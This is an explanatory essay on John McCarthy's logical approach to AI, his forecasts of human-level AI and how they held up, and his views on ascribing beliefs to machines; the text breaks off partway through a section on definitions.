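# John McCarthy's forecasts of human-level AI and his views on machine minds

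## Who was John McCarthy, and what did he think human-level AI would require?

John McCarthy (1927–2011) was an American mathematician and computer scientist who named artificial intelligence and helped found the field. His goal was what he came to call human-level AI, meaning programs that match people at solving problems and at getting what they aim for in the world. He thought the main obstacle was common sense, the everyday knowledge and reasoning about objects, events, actions and other people that almost every adult has. His own approach was logical AI. *Concepts of Logical AI* (McCarthy 2000) defines this as an approach in which sentences of logic represent an agent's world, goals and current situation, and the agent decides what to do by inferring that some action is appropriate to the goals.

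McCarthy earned a degree in mathematics at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1948 and a doctorate on partial differential equations at Princeton in 1951. Nilsson (2012), in *John McCarthy*, traces his interest in thinking machines to a symposium on the brain and behavior that he attended at Caltech in September 1948. He joined Dartmouth College in 1955 and led the writing of the proposal for its 1956 workshop on "artificial intelligence". In 1958, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he began work on Lisp, a programming language for manipulating symbols, which soon became the usual language of AI research. He was also the first to suggest time-sharing, the use of one computer by several people at once. Stanford hired him as a full professor in 1962, and he directed its AI laboratory from 1965 to 1980, according to Stanford Engineering's *Stanford's John McCarthy,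 seminal figure of artificial intelligence is dead at 84*. He won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, in 1971, and retired at the start of 2001.

### The Advice Taker

McCarthy spent the rest of his life on a research program that began with *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960), a paper he read at a conference in Teddington, England, in November 1958. He started from a limitation of the learning programs of the day. Arthur Samuel's checkers program improved by adjusting the weights it gave to features of a position. It could never have discovered the opposition, a strategic principle of the game, because no setting of the weights expressed it. McCarthy concluded that a program can learn only what it could also be told, so he proposed to first build a program that could be told things.

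He called the proposed program the Advice Taker. An ordinary program is a list of commands, and whoever changes it must know how it works. People mostly instruct each other by describing the situation and adding a few words about what they want. The Advice Taker would accept such statements, written in logic, and its user would need to know little or nothing about how it worked. McCarthy defined a program as having common sense if it deduces for itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it already knows and anything it is told.

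His example was a man at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. Five premises give locations: at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home), at(home, county) and at(airport, county). Another makes *at* transitive, so that the desk, being at home, is also in the county. Two more establish that one can walk around the home and drive around the county, and two rules define when it is possible to walk or drive from one place to another. Further premises link actions to their results and allow the program to chain them. The program deduces that walking to the car and then driving would get the man to the airport. Under a last premise, if a sequence of actions leads to something wanted, the first action should be done. The deduction therefore ends with do(go(desk, car, walking)).

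The philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, said the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He argued that if *at* means something like "in the immediate neighborhood of", it can't be transitive, since everything would then be near everything else. He also doubted that "walk to your car" could follow from the premises by sound deduction, since a taxi might be cheaper or the man could cancel his flight. The example left out the time of the flight, the distance and the speed of the car. The question Bar-Hillel called decisive was how a machine with countless millions of facts in memory would pick out the few it needs as premises.

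McCarthy replied that *at* was only a convenient name for the relation between a place and a larger place containing it, and that he had meant the example as a way to think about kinds of reasoning, with no practical use. He had kept the premises general on purpose. For *n* places in the county, there would be n(n − 1)/2 facts of the form "one can drive from here to there." Nobody remembers all of those, so he thought it would be cheating to give them to the machine. He agreed that practical problems would need a more complex model, but he held that the small one already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that solving them would make it easy to add the complexity.

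The second half of that forecast did badly, and Bar-Hillel had correctly identified its weakness. The 1958 paper only sketched how the program would select facts. The program would look up rules filed under the form of its goal, first under "want to be at the airport", then under "want to be at *x*", then under "want *x*". In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, a 1996 talk, McCarthy wrote that neither he nor anyone else had made a start on expressing such guidance as statements. He thought the largest gap between human and computer performance lay there.

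### Situations and the frame problem

McCarthy gave a longer answer to Bar-Hillel in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), written with Patrick Hayes. The paper distinguished an epistemological part of intelligence from a heuristic part. The epistemological part is a representation of the world from which the solution to a problem follows. The heuristic part is the mechanism that finds the solution and decides what to do. McCarthy and Hayes illustrated the distinction with an imaginary "Missouri program" (motto: "Show me"), which would not look for plans itself. A person would give it a proof that some plan achieves its goal, and it would check the steps and act if they held. Such a program would need all of the epistemological part but almost none of the heuristic part.

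McCarthy and Patrick Hayes thought most AI research had gone into search, so they wrote about representation. They wanted a notation to be "epistemologically adequate", meaning that it can express the facts that a person or machine actually has. A description of the world as particles and forces might be true in every detail and still fail this test, because nobody could use it to record that John is at home.

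Their notation was the situation calculus. A situation, written *s*, is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe one completely, so the program only ever has some facts about it. A fluent is anything whose value depends on the situation: raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place *x* in situation *s*. The third ingredient is result(p, σ, s), the situation that comes about when person *p* carries out action σ in situation *s*. With these one can write down what actions do. If *p* has a key that fits a safe, and is at the safe, then:

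at(p, safe, s) ∧ has(p, key, s) ∧ fits(key, safe) → open(safe, result(p, unlock(safe, key), s))

In words, the safe is open in the situation that results when *p* unlocks it with the key.

McCarthy and Hayes ran into trouble when they tried to prove the result of two actions in a row. In their example, a man looks up a friend's number in the telephone book and then dials it. The premises are that he has a book and a telephone, that the book lists the friend, that the friend is at home, and that dialing the number of someone who is at home starts a conversation. These premises don't prove that a conversation will start, because they don't guarantee that the friend is still at home and the telephone still in the room after the man has looked up the number. McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by writing into the rule for looking up numbers that these facts stay the same, and admitted that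 the repair was "quite ad hoc".

The frame problem is the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unaffected fact. A program with 100 kinds of action and 1,000 changeable facts could need up to 100,000 such statements, nearly all of them like "looking up a number does not move the sofa". Philosophers later applied the name to broader puzzles, which *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* distinguishes from the logical problem of 1969. McCarthy discussed two more problems alongside it. The qualification problem is how to avoid stating every precondition of an action. For example, wearing clothes is a precondition of airline travel, but no travel agent mentions it. The ramification problem concerns an action's side effects.

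### Reasoning that can be taken back

Ordinary logic has no good way to express what is normally true, such as that telephones stay where they are or that airline passengers wear clothes. It is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added. McCarthy (1983), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, gave an everyday example of nonmonotonic reasoning. If you know that he has a car, you conclude that you might ask him for a ride. You drop that conclusion when you learn that the car is being repaired, and return to it when you hear that the car will be ready in half an hour. Each new fact changes the conclusion without contradicting the earlier facts.

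Marvin Minsky, who had started the AI project at MIT with McCarthy, was among those who pointed out that intelligent programs would need it. Minsky came to regard logic as the wrong foundation and studied how people actually think, through pattern recognition and analogy. McCarthy chose instead to extend logic. In the late 1970s he developed circumscription, which assumes that as few things are abnormal as the known facts allow.

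The standard example concerns flight, and McCarthy (2004) still used it in lecture slides. Things normally do not fly, birds normally do, and penguins normally do not. The predicate *Ab* stands for "abnormal". Because a thing can be abnormal in one respect and normal in another, *Ab* applies to numbered aspects of a thing:

1. ¬Ab(Aspect1(x)) → ¬flies(x). A thing that is normal in aspect 1 does not fly.
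2. bird(x) → Ab(Aspect1(x)). Birds are abnormal in aspect 1.
3. bird(x) ∧ ¬Ab(Aspect2(x)) → flies(x). A bird that is normal in aspect 2 flies.
4. penguin(x) → Ab(Aspect2(x)). Penguins are abnormal in aspect 2.
5. penguin(x) ∧ ¬Ab(Aspect3(x)) → ¬flies(x). A penguin that is normal in aspect 3 does not fly.

By ordinary deduction these sentences settle very little. Suppose that Tweety is a bird and not a penguin. Rule 3 makes Tweety fly only if Tweety is normal in aspect 2, and no sentence guarantees that. Circumscription adds the guarantee. Let *E* be the conjunction of the five sentences. The rule keeps fixed which things are birds and which are penguins, lets *flies* vary, and accepts only those interpretations in which *Ab* is minimal:

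E(Ab, flies) ∧ ∀Ab′ ∀flies′ [E(Ab′, flies′) → ¬(Ab′ < Ab)]

Here Ab′ < Ab means that everything abnormal under Ab′ is also abnormal under Ab, but not the other way round. The formula is true exactly when the five sentences hold and no other choice of *Ab* and *flies* would make them hold with strictly fewer abnormalities.

Only rules 2 and 4 ever force anything to be abnormal. Rule 2 forces aspect 1 for every bird, and rule 4 forces aspect 2 for every penguin. Let *Ab* be true of exactly these and of nothing else. All five sentences can then hold together, and since no interpretation can do with less, this is the minimum. (The argument assumes that different aspects are different objects.) What remains is to read off who flies:

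| What *x* is | Aspects forced to be abnormal | Rule that decides | Does *x* fly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither bird nor penguin | None | 1 | No |
| A bird but not a penguin | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| A bird and a penguin | 1 and 2 | 5 | No |

The sentences never state that penguins are birds, but a penguin that was not a bird would be normal in aspect 1, so by rule 1 it would not fly either. So in every case *x* flies if and only if *x* is a bird and not a penguin, or flies(x) ≡ bird(x) ∧ ¬penguin(x). If Tweety turns out to be a penguin, we can drop the conclusion that Tweety flies without deleting any sentences. To cover ostriches, we add two more sentences like 4 and 5 and leave the others unchanged.

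McCarthy saw the same pattern in conversation and law. If he hires you to build a bird cage and you leave off the top, a judge will let him refuse to pay. If you put a top on and he objects that his bird is a penguin, the judge will side with you, because McCarthy should have said so.

Circumscription could also be applied to the frame problem, by assuming that a fact survives an action unless something abnormal happens to it. In 1986 McCarthy hoped that a simple theory of abnormality would cover all such cases, but ten years later he reported that this "didn't work out when I tried it". By 2004 he counted the frame, qualification and ramification problems as "significantly solved" within the situation calculus. Events that overlap in time or unfold continuously still had no satisfactory treatment.

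### Why a narrow expert was not enough

By the early 1980s AI had a commercial product, the expert system, which did well in one specialty without any of this machinery. McCarthy used MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis, as his test case. MYCIN prompted the user for symptoms, laboratory results and suspected organisms, then applied if-then rules to recommend antibiotics. It scored better than medical students, interns and practicing physicians, and about as well as specialists. But if a user entered that the patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing more. McCarthy observed that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die from loss of fluids long before that.

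McCarthy traced the failure to what MYCIN could represent. Its variables could stand for bacteria, symptoms, tests, antibiotics and treatments, but not for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. It never compared two patients, so it would have been hard to modify to learn from its cases. It also could not answer the question "What will happen if I give this patient penicillin?" When told about a bacterium discovered after the program was completed, it printed "unrecognized response". McCarthy called such systems brittle because people found them hard to extend beyond their original scope, and the systems usually gave no sign when they were being used outside it.

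McCarthy accepted that some programs could be useful without common sense. Chess programs had none, and a doctor who used MYCIN would know to treat the diarrhea. He objected that in each case a human had decided beforehand what the program had to consider, whereas a human-level program would have to decide this for itself.

### The requirements

In his 1996 talk, McCarthy turned this complaint into a general thesis. A physicist who computes a comet's path has decided in advance which forces to consider. McCarthy called this a bounded informatic situation, and thought that almost all experimental work in AI took place in one. People live in what he called the common sense informatic situation, where the known facts are incomplete and anything might turn out to be relevant.

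McCarthy gave the example of an exam question that asks students to find the height of a building with a barometer. The expected answer uses the difference in air pressure between the ground and the roof. But a student could also drop the barometer and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, lower it on a string and measure the string, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the figure. Nobody could list in advance all the knowledge an examiner needs to grade such answers, yet examiners can grade them. McCarthy contended that the key to human-level AI is to build systems that succeed in this kind of situation.

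The talk and the 2004 slides list what that would take. The main items are these:

- Elaboration tolerance, the ability to take in new facts without redesign by a person. McCarthy's test was the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a small boat. Tell a person that one of the missionaries can walk on water, or that there is one chance in ten that the river is too rough, and he simply adjusts. McCarthy collected about 25 such variations, and wanted a program to absorb each one as an added sentence.
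- Inferring reality from appearance. A camera delivers flat images, but the world contains solid objects that persist when out of sight, and an agent has to reason about the objects.
- Working with concepts that have no exact definition. For many rocks there is no truth about whether they belong to Mount Everest, and yet it is simply true that Hillary and Tenzing climbed it in 1953.
- Knowledge of other agents, with their own goals, likes and fears.
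- Self-awareness. An agent has to count itself among the objects and agents in the world, and to observe what is going on in its own mind.
- Independence, so that no human has to revise the agent's concepts when experience goes against them.
- Counterfactual reasoning. A driver who passes on a hill can face a charge of reckless driving because of the car that might have been coming.

McCarthy added that these requirements hold whether the agent is "logic based or an imitation of biology, e.g. a neural net". He thought that neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections, should work eventually, though they would have to take a more general approach. He also accepted that a learning system might reach human level without anyone understanding how. He described logic as the most awkward approach "except for all the others that have been tried", and preferred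 it partly because reaching human level with logic would also mean understanding how it was done.

He also did not expect a learner to start from nothing. On *John McCarthy's Home Page*, he summarized his unfinished essay *The Well-Designed Child* as concerning the initial knowledge that makes a baby more competent than a "Cartesian baby", which would have to work out from its own sensations that a world exists. In 2004, he gave the idea of flexible, fairly lasting three-dimensional objects as an example of something built into newborns but still missing from programs.

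### The dispute with Dreyfus

All this presupposes that someone can write common sense down. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, denied this for decades, at greatest length in a book later reissued as *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, he argued that psychological notions mesh so completely with the rest of human life that it may be impossible to spell them out in the explicit, context-free form that a computer needs. In *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98* (1998), he used a story about a birthday present. Janet plans to give Jack a kite, but Jack already has one and will make her take it back. Any four-year-old knows that "it" is the new kite. A programmer might add the rule that people do not want two things of the same kind, but the rule is false of dollar bills, marbles and cookies. Those exceptions have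 exceptions too, since a child can have too many marbles, and one cookie may be enough if it is giant, though not for the Cookie Monster.

McCarthy and Dreyfus argued over this for years, and McCarthy reviewed Dreyfus's book in *Artificial Intelligence* in 1996, in the same volume as *What Computers Still Can't Do: five reviews and a response*. He had already defended his position in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense* (McCarthy 1990), where he argued that critics owed much of their plausibility to the poor choice of predicates in the examples they attacked and to ignoring nonmonotonic reasoning. He thought that presenting a common sense problem well goes a long way toward formalizing it. Dreyfus had said in 1972 that computers could not have "ambiguity tolerance". McCarthy answered that a program can assume by default that a phrase has one meaning, and split the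 concept in two when the assumption leads to a contradiction.

That is a fair reply to part of the kite example. The numbered aspects in the penguin axioms handle exceptions to exceptions, so such exceptions do not prove the case against logic. The reply does not address the worry that the exceptions never run out, or Bar-Hillel's old question of how a program finds the exception that matters.

Hubert Dreyfus and McCarthy agreed more about the evidence than their tone suggests. Dreyfus conceded that a catalogue of AI's failures does not prove intelligent machines impossible. McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, an answer to Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, conceded that the common sense problem was "indeed unsolved to this day". They disagreed about which side had to make the next argument. Dreyfus wanted the optimists to show how a program could include human context or do without it.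 McCarthy said that science takes a long time and that a slow start proves nothing. He pointed out that researchers had formulated the common sense problem in the 1950s and had only thought of formalizing nonmonotonic reasoning in the late 1970s.

The Dreyfus brothers also suggested that a child who plays for years with solids and liquids may learn typical cases and typical responses to them, and that there may be no theory of everyday physics simpler than a list of those cases. The list would be useless without an ability to recognize similarity. Elsewhere they described a contest between two schools of AI, one that used computers to manipulate symbols by logic and one that used them to model the brain and learn by statistics. McCarthy accepted that AI might need processes other than logical inference. But he objected that the brothers hadn't described the ability to recognize similarity,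 and said it would have to match the parts of things as well as the wholes. He was right that they offered no mechanism. Neural networks later learned to recognize similarity from examples, without anyone writing down a theory of solids and liquids. That supports the brothers on method, but it is evidence against Hubert Dreyfus's claim that computers "can't be clever".

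## When did he expect human-level AI, and how have his forecasts held up?

From at least 1972, McCarthy said that human-level AI might take five years or five hundred, because it depended on discoveries nobody had made yet. He was probably more optimistic before then, though the most specific evidence for this comes from other people.

### Early hopes

In August 1955 McCarthy, Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and the information theorist Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund the Dartmouth workshop. They based the proposal on the conjecture that people could, at least in theory, describe any part of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, but they did not forecast when machines would reach human-level intelligence. The proposal lists four aims: to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve kinds of problems then reserved for humans,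 and improve themselves. The organizers thought that ten people working for two months could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these.

In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, an account dated October 2006, McCarthy wrote that he had hoped for a breakthrough toward human-level AI but that it did not happen. He gave two practical reasons for the workshop's shortcomings. The foundation paid only half of what the organizers had asked for, and the participants came at different times and kept to their own research. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts, quotes him as saying at a conference in 2006 that the main reason the workshop fell short of his expectations was that "AI is harder than we thought".

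The roboticist Hans Moravec, who joined the Stanford laboratory years after it began, wrote in a 1988 book that McCarthy founded the project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Markoff, in *Optimism as Artificial Intelligence Pioneers Reunite*, a 2009 newspaper essay, attributed the ten-year figure to McCarthy's first proposal to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon's research funder. Markoff (2011) repeated the goal in an obituary. Neither Moravec nor Markoff quoted the proposal. The Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (1974) described its general goal since July 1963 as research in artificial intelligence, and ARPA's first grant supported only six people. McCarthy may still have proposed the ten-year goal, since a small grant application can include an ambitious target, but these reports of it are secondhand.

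At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who doubted that machines would soon think, that Pierce's general picture was "almost completely false" because it was based on computers as they were then. He gave no timetable. In a 1984 interview with the journalist George Johnson, he said, "Things have been slower than I'd hoped, but perhaps not slower than I expected," and added that he had never thought the problems were almost solved. Johnson (1984), in *The State of the Art*, also reported that McCarthy compared the field to genetics, which took about a century to get from Mendel's peas to the structure of DNA.

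Muehlhauser guessed that McCarthy's earliest expectations were close to those of Minsky, who said in 1961 that machines might surpass people "within our lifetime". That seems more likely than McCarthy's own 1984 account, a recollection he qualified with "perhaps". If McCarthy ever did expect human-level AI within a decade, he stopped expecting it before the decade ended.

### Five years or five hundred

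McCarthy gave the "five to 500 years" estimate in a letter of April 21, 1972 to Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, which set out the position McCarthy would take at a planned conference. Muehlhauser had not found the estimate anywhere before 1977, so the letter is evidence that McCarthy was using it five years earlier.

McCarthy said it was probably possible to make programs more intelligent than humans in every way. He thought nobody knew how long this would take, because some fundamental discoveries were missing and researchers had most likely not identified the fundamental problems. It might take a stroke of genius like Newton's or Einstein's. The time needed "may be five hundred years, but it may be only five years".

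His third point was that robots and people would probably never live as equal partners, as they do in science fiction, because a machine as intelligent as a person would become much more intelligent "with just the next generation computer". On this view, machines would pass quickly through human level, so a forecast of human-level AI is also a forecast of AI well beyond that level.

McCarthy was more cautious than many of his colleagues, but his view was not unusual. At about the same time, Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years.

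A year after the letter, McCarthy explained why he would not name a date. In *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), a memorandum about AI research and its government funding, he wrote that nobody understood intelligence well enough to define a development program likely to produce high intelligence in a specific time. He compared the task to designing an artificial animal in DNA that would have specified properties and breed true. He thought some narrower goals were more predictable. Computer vision as good as a human's was also beyond planning, but a development program could probably produce vision good enough for factories, cars and weapons. When he revised the memorandum in 1975, he changed "high intelligence" to "high general intelligence", which made the distinction clearer.

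He took the same position against Sir James Lighthill, a hydrodynamicist who had reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council and found it disappointing. One of Lighthill's complaints was that chess programs had reached only the level of an experienced amateur. McCarthy replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that he could not see how to set a date by which programs must play master-level chess for the field not to be considered disappointing. He also criticized several AI researchers who had invented general problem-solving schemes, believed that any ability would fit into them, and published predictions of what computers would do and by when. He wished they would express their hopes more cautiously.

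He had once broken this rule himself. In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet him £250 that no program would beat Levy in a match within ten years. McCarthy lost the bet, having told Lighthill's readers that he would be disappointed but "not extremely surprised" if chess programs had not improved enough by 1978.

### The Einsteins

McCarthy's best-known forecast is a joke about how much genius and money human-level AI would take. The earliest printing that Muehlhauser found is in a 1977 article, where McCarthy also said that the field needed "conceptual breakthroughs". Later versions differ:

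| Date | Reported by | What AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | An article quoted by Muehlhauser | 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins first |
| 1978, according to a 2009 essay | Markoff | 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects |
| Undated, in a 2011 obituary | Markoff | 1.8 Einsteins and one-tenth of the Manhattan Project's resources |

In BBVA OpenMind's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, Beatriz Guillén Torres also dates the longer version to 1978. She describes McCarthy as resigned and says he had to give up his "purist idea" of AI near the end of his research career.

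The 1977 wording does not support this. McCarthy said "you want the Einsteins first", and in the same remark gave his estimate of five to 500 years. The Manhattan Project was a huge engineering effort that built on physics already discovered. McCarthy's point was that AI still lacked the discoveries it needed, so a crash program would be premature. The 1973 memorandum makes the same argument.

McCarthy (1978), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a draft for an encyclopedia, still described the ultimate goal as making computers more intelligent than people. He wrote that human-level intelligence outside narrow domains would remain "far off" until somebody made a breakthrough in giving programs a general view of the world. But he was then developing circumscription, which he hoped would be part of that breakthrough.

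In a 2004 lecture slide, McCarthy answered "Sure" to the question of whether we would ever reach human-level AI, but his estimate of when was still "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." Two years later, at AI@50, a Dartmouth conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the 1956 workshop there, he said that human-level AI was likely but not assured by 2056. This forecast was more definite than anything in his earlier statements.

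### Checking the narrower claims

McCarthy's range of 1977 to 2472 is too wide to refute, but he also made claims that can be checked against later events. By December 2026, AI models built from large neural networks could write software, discuss almost any subject and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

In his 2004 slides, McCarthy noted that go programs were far weaker than chess programs. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) called this a "scandalous weakness" that research would overcome sooner or later. That took until March 2016, nine years later, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

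His explanation of why go programs were weak has held up less well. He thought that a player must divide a go position into smaller positions, analyze each, and then work out how they interact. In his reply to Lighthill, he had written that a successful go program would "certainly" need this ability. AlphaGo combined a search through possible moves with neural networks trained on human games and on games against itself. Nobody programmed it to divide the board. The networks may have learned to do something similar, but its designers could build a champion program without first understanding how to do this.

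He had made a similar mistake about chess. In his reply to Lighthill, he expected that programs would not reach master level until programmers could easily put general patterns of position into them. By 2007 he acknowledged that chess programs played at grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". He regarded this as a failure to learn what chess could teach about intelligence. That is a reasonable scientific complaint, but he had still underestimated how far machines could get without the mechanisms he thought essential.

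In his 1978 draft, McCarthy described an old plan to make a machine understand English and then let it read textbooks, encyclopedias and scientific articles. The obstacle was that understanding required some initial knowledge, which nobody knew how to give a computer in a sufficiently general form. In 2007 he wrote that programs still did not understand language well enough to learn much by reading, though he expected the idea to work eventually. It did, but in a different order. Large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text, acquired English and much of their knowledge of science from the same enormous body of writing, without anyone supplying the initial knowledge first.

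### Were bigger neural networks enough?

In one of his 2004 slides, McCarthy asked whether "more of the same" would produce human-level AI, and listed three candidates: computers 1,000 times faster, more axioms of the same kind in Cyc (a large hand-built collection of common sense facts), and bigger neural nets. He answered "No." He thought the field most likely needed fundamental new ideas, and told his audience that his own were probably not enough either.

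One can argue that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was the new idea he was waiting for. Researchers had to find ways to train such networks reliably. In 2017 they introduced the transformer, a design that lets a network relate each word in a passage to the others. They then learned to train a model on general text before refining it with feedback. A network from 2004, however large, would have had none of these advances. The pace of improvement in algorithms also suggests more than a continuation of old methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) put many tests and models on a common scale and estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so a developer can reach the same level of ability a year later with roughly a sixth of the computation.

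There is also a good case for the other side. The basic training method was already decades old in 2004, and many later inventions mattered because they let researchers train larger networks on more data. None of them was the kind of idea McCarthy had in mind. He wanted ways to represent actions, objects and the reality behind appearances, whereas these inventions were better ways to train networks that find their own representations.

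McCarthy was right that enlarging the networks of 2004 would not have been enough. But a funder who took his "No" as advice would have rejected the approach that has made the most progress. He also badly underrated the importance of computing power. In 2007 he thought that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Nobody has proved him wrong about that, but the successful systems have all used far more computation than a 1977 machine could supply.

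Two of his other remarks have held up better. In his reply to Lighthill, he criticized the inventors of general schemes but added that one such scheme would most likely prove adequate in the end. Deep learning is the best candidate so far. He also conceded that a learning system might succeed without anyone understanding it. Researchers in 2026 could build models that did much of what he wanted, but could not fully explain how those models reached their answers.

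### Is there a Moore's law for AI?

Another slide concerned the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. McCarthy understood him to claim that the performance of AI doubled every two years. McCarthy denied that AI had an equivalent of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chao and Aggarwal's notes on a meeting of AI researchers, *AAAI Fellows' Symposium* (2006), record that he listed the timing of human-level AI under the heading "Kurzweil's blunder".

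The estimate by Ho and colleagues comes closest to a counterexample. A sixfold gain each year means doubling in less than five months. But the estimate measures how much computation a given level of ability requires, not "performance" in general, which has no unit that could double. It also covers a much shorter period than the decades over which Moore's law held. McCarthy was right that no such law existed in 2004, but he was too quick to assume that progress would depend on rare strokes of genius, since much of it turned out to be steady enough to measure.

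### What remained unreliable

In his 1972 letter, McCarthy wrote as if intelligence were a single level that a machine would reach and then pass. He gave a better description in 2007, when he denied that intelligence is a single thing and observed that a program may have abilities that children develop only as teenagers while lacking some that two-year-olds have.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already gotten wrong, so it exaggerates how often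 models fail in ordinary use. But it shows that inferring reality from appearance, one of McCarthy's requirements for human-level AI, was still a weak point in late 2026 for models that could do advanced mathematics.

### What a range of 5 to 500 years tells a planner

McCarthy's range of 5 to 500 years is almost useless for predicting a date, and the probabilities it implies depend on how the chances are spread within it, which he never specified. If every year in the range is equally likely, the chance of human-level AI is about 3% within 20 years and 9% within 50. If the chances are instead spread evenly over ratios, so that a wait of 5 to 50 years is as likely as one of 50 to 500, the figures are 30% and 50%. A government could reasonably ignore the first forecast for a generation, but not the second.

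McCarthy's remark at AI@50 suggests that he meant something closer to the second reading. He could not have called human-level AI "likely" within 50 years if he had thought the chance was 9%. The second reading puts the midpoint of his 1972 forecast, made in a letter, at 2022, which looks impressive. But it puts the midpoint of the forecast in his 2004 slides at 2054, because he gave the same range counted from a later date.

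This is defensible if human-level AI depends on a discovery that could come at any time. A long wait would not make the discovery more likely to come soon, just as an atom that has not decayed for a century is no more likely to decay soon than it was before. But this defense assumes that nothing learned in those 32 years had made the discovery look nearer or further away, and McCarthy himself thought the field had made progress.

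Given this uncertainty, McCarthy advised planners that they could schedule development for narrow applications, as he had suggested for vision in 1973, but not for general intelligence. He told the 2006 symposium that an agency seeking general intelligence should give young researchers fellowships to pursue their own ideas, and that perhaps one in 20 would break through. He expected more from this than from research programs recommended by committees.

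The advice included no way to tell when the short end of the range had become more likely. His own lists of missing abilities could have provided one. Programs mastered go in 2016 and were learning a great deal from text within a few years. A planner watching for both abilities would have had good reason by about 2020 to stop taking the 500-year figure seriously.

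## In what sense did he think machines could have beliefs, consciousness and free will?

McCarthy held that a machine has a belief when saying so tells us the same thing about the machine as it would about a person. By this standard, he credited thermostats with three beliefs and chess programs with a little free will. He thought a human-level robot would need many, but not all, features of human consciousness. He explained in some detail what these mental states would do for a machine, but said much less about whether the machine would experience anything.

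### When does a machine believe something?

McCarthy set out his theory in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy 1979). He held that it is legitimate to ascribe a belief, a want or another mental quality to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person. The ascription is useful when it helps someone understand the machine, predict its behavior, repair it or improve it.

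McCarthy thought it could be useful to ascribe beliefs to a program even when its complete text is available. The text makes it possible in principle to simulate whatever the program will do, but people usually can't observe its current state, and the simulation might run a billion times too slowly. Suppose a time-sharing system refuses to run a user's job. The system may believe that the user doesn't want to run the job, has just run it, or has used up his quota. A person can often test these ideas while knowing surprisingly little about how the system works, and then look at the details only to find out how the false belief arose.

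McCarthy considered mental qualities one at a time because machines have "rather varied little minds". In an early draft of *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, a magazine article, McCarthy (1983) explained why he did not start by defining a mind and then checking which machines had one. A definition that included most human qualities would exclude every existing machine, and people would lose the help of their everyday psychology in understanding machines. He did not use complexity as the test either, because a car is more complex than a thermostat, but it is hard to name anything a car believes.

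### The thermostat

McCarthy's simplest example was a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves the heat alone. He ascribed three possible beliefs to it (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal (that the room should be OK).

The thermostat has no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. It doesn't believe that it believes the room is too hot, and it doesn't understand the concept "too cold", which is a term we use to describe its state.

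McCarthy admitted that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he had chosen the example partly to provoke. In the 1983 draft he compared a thermostat to the number one and a stone to zero. People who only ever counted single objects would not bother with numbers, but a good number system still includes both one and zero.

Describing machines as having beliefs becomes more useful when something breaks. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house was too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was wrong. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but a valve was stuck. The system did not know that it had failed, so it couldn't report the failure or work around it. McCarthy concluded that a better system would know whether its actions had succeeded.

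### Two kinds of definition

Philosophers had struggled to define belief or intention in terms of physical states. McCarthy blamed their methods of definition and proposed two others.

One approach is to define a concept relative to an approximate theory, a simplified account of part of the world. Suppose a ski instructor says a student would not have fallen if he had bent his knees. A second instructor blames the student's weight, but agrees with the first after they watch a film of the fall. They can settle the question without imagining a whole alternative world because they share a theory of skiing in which knees and weight are separate factors.

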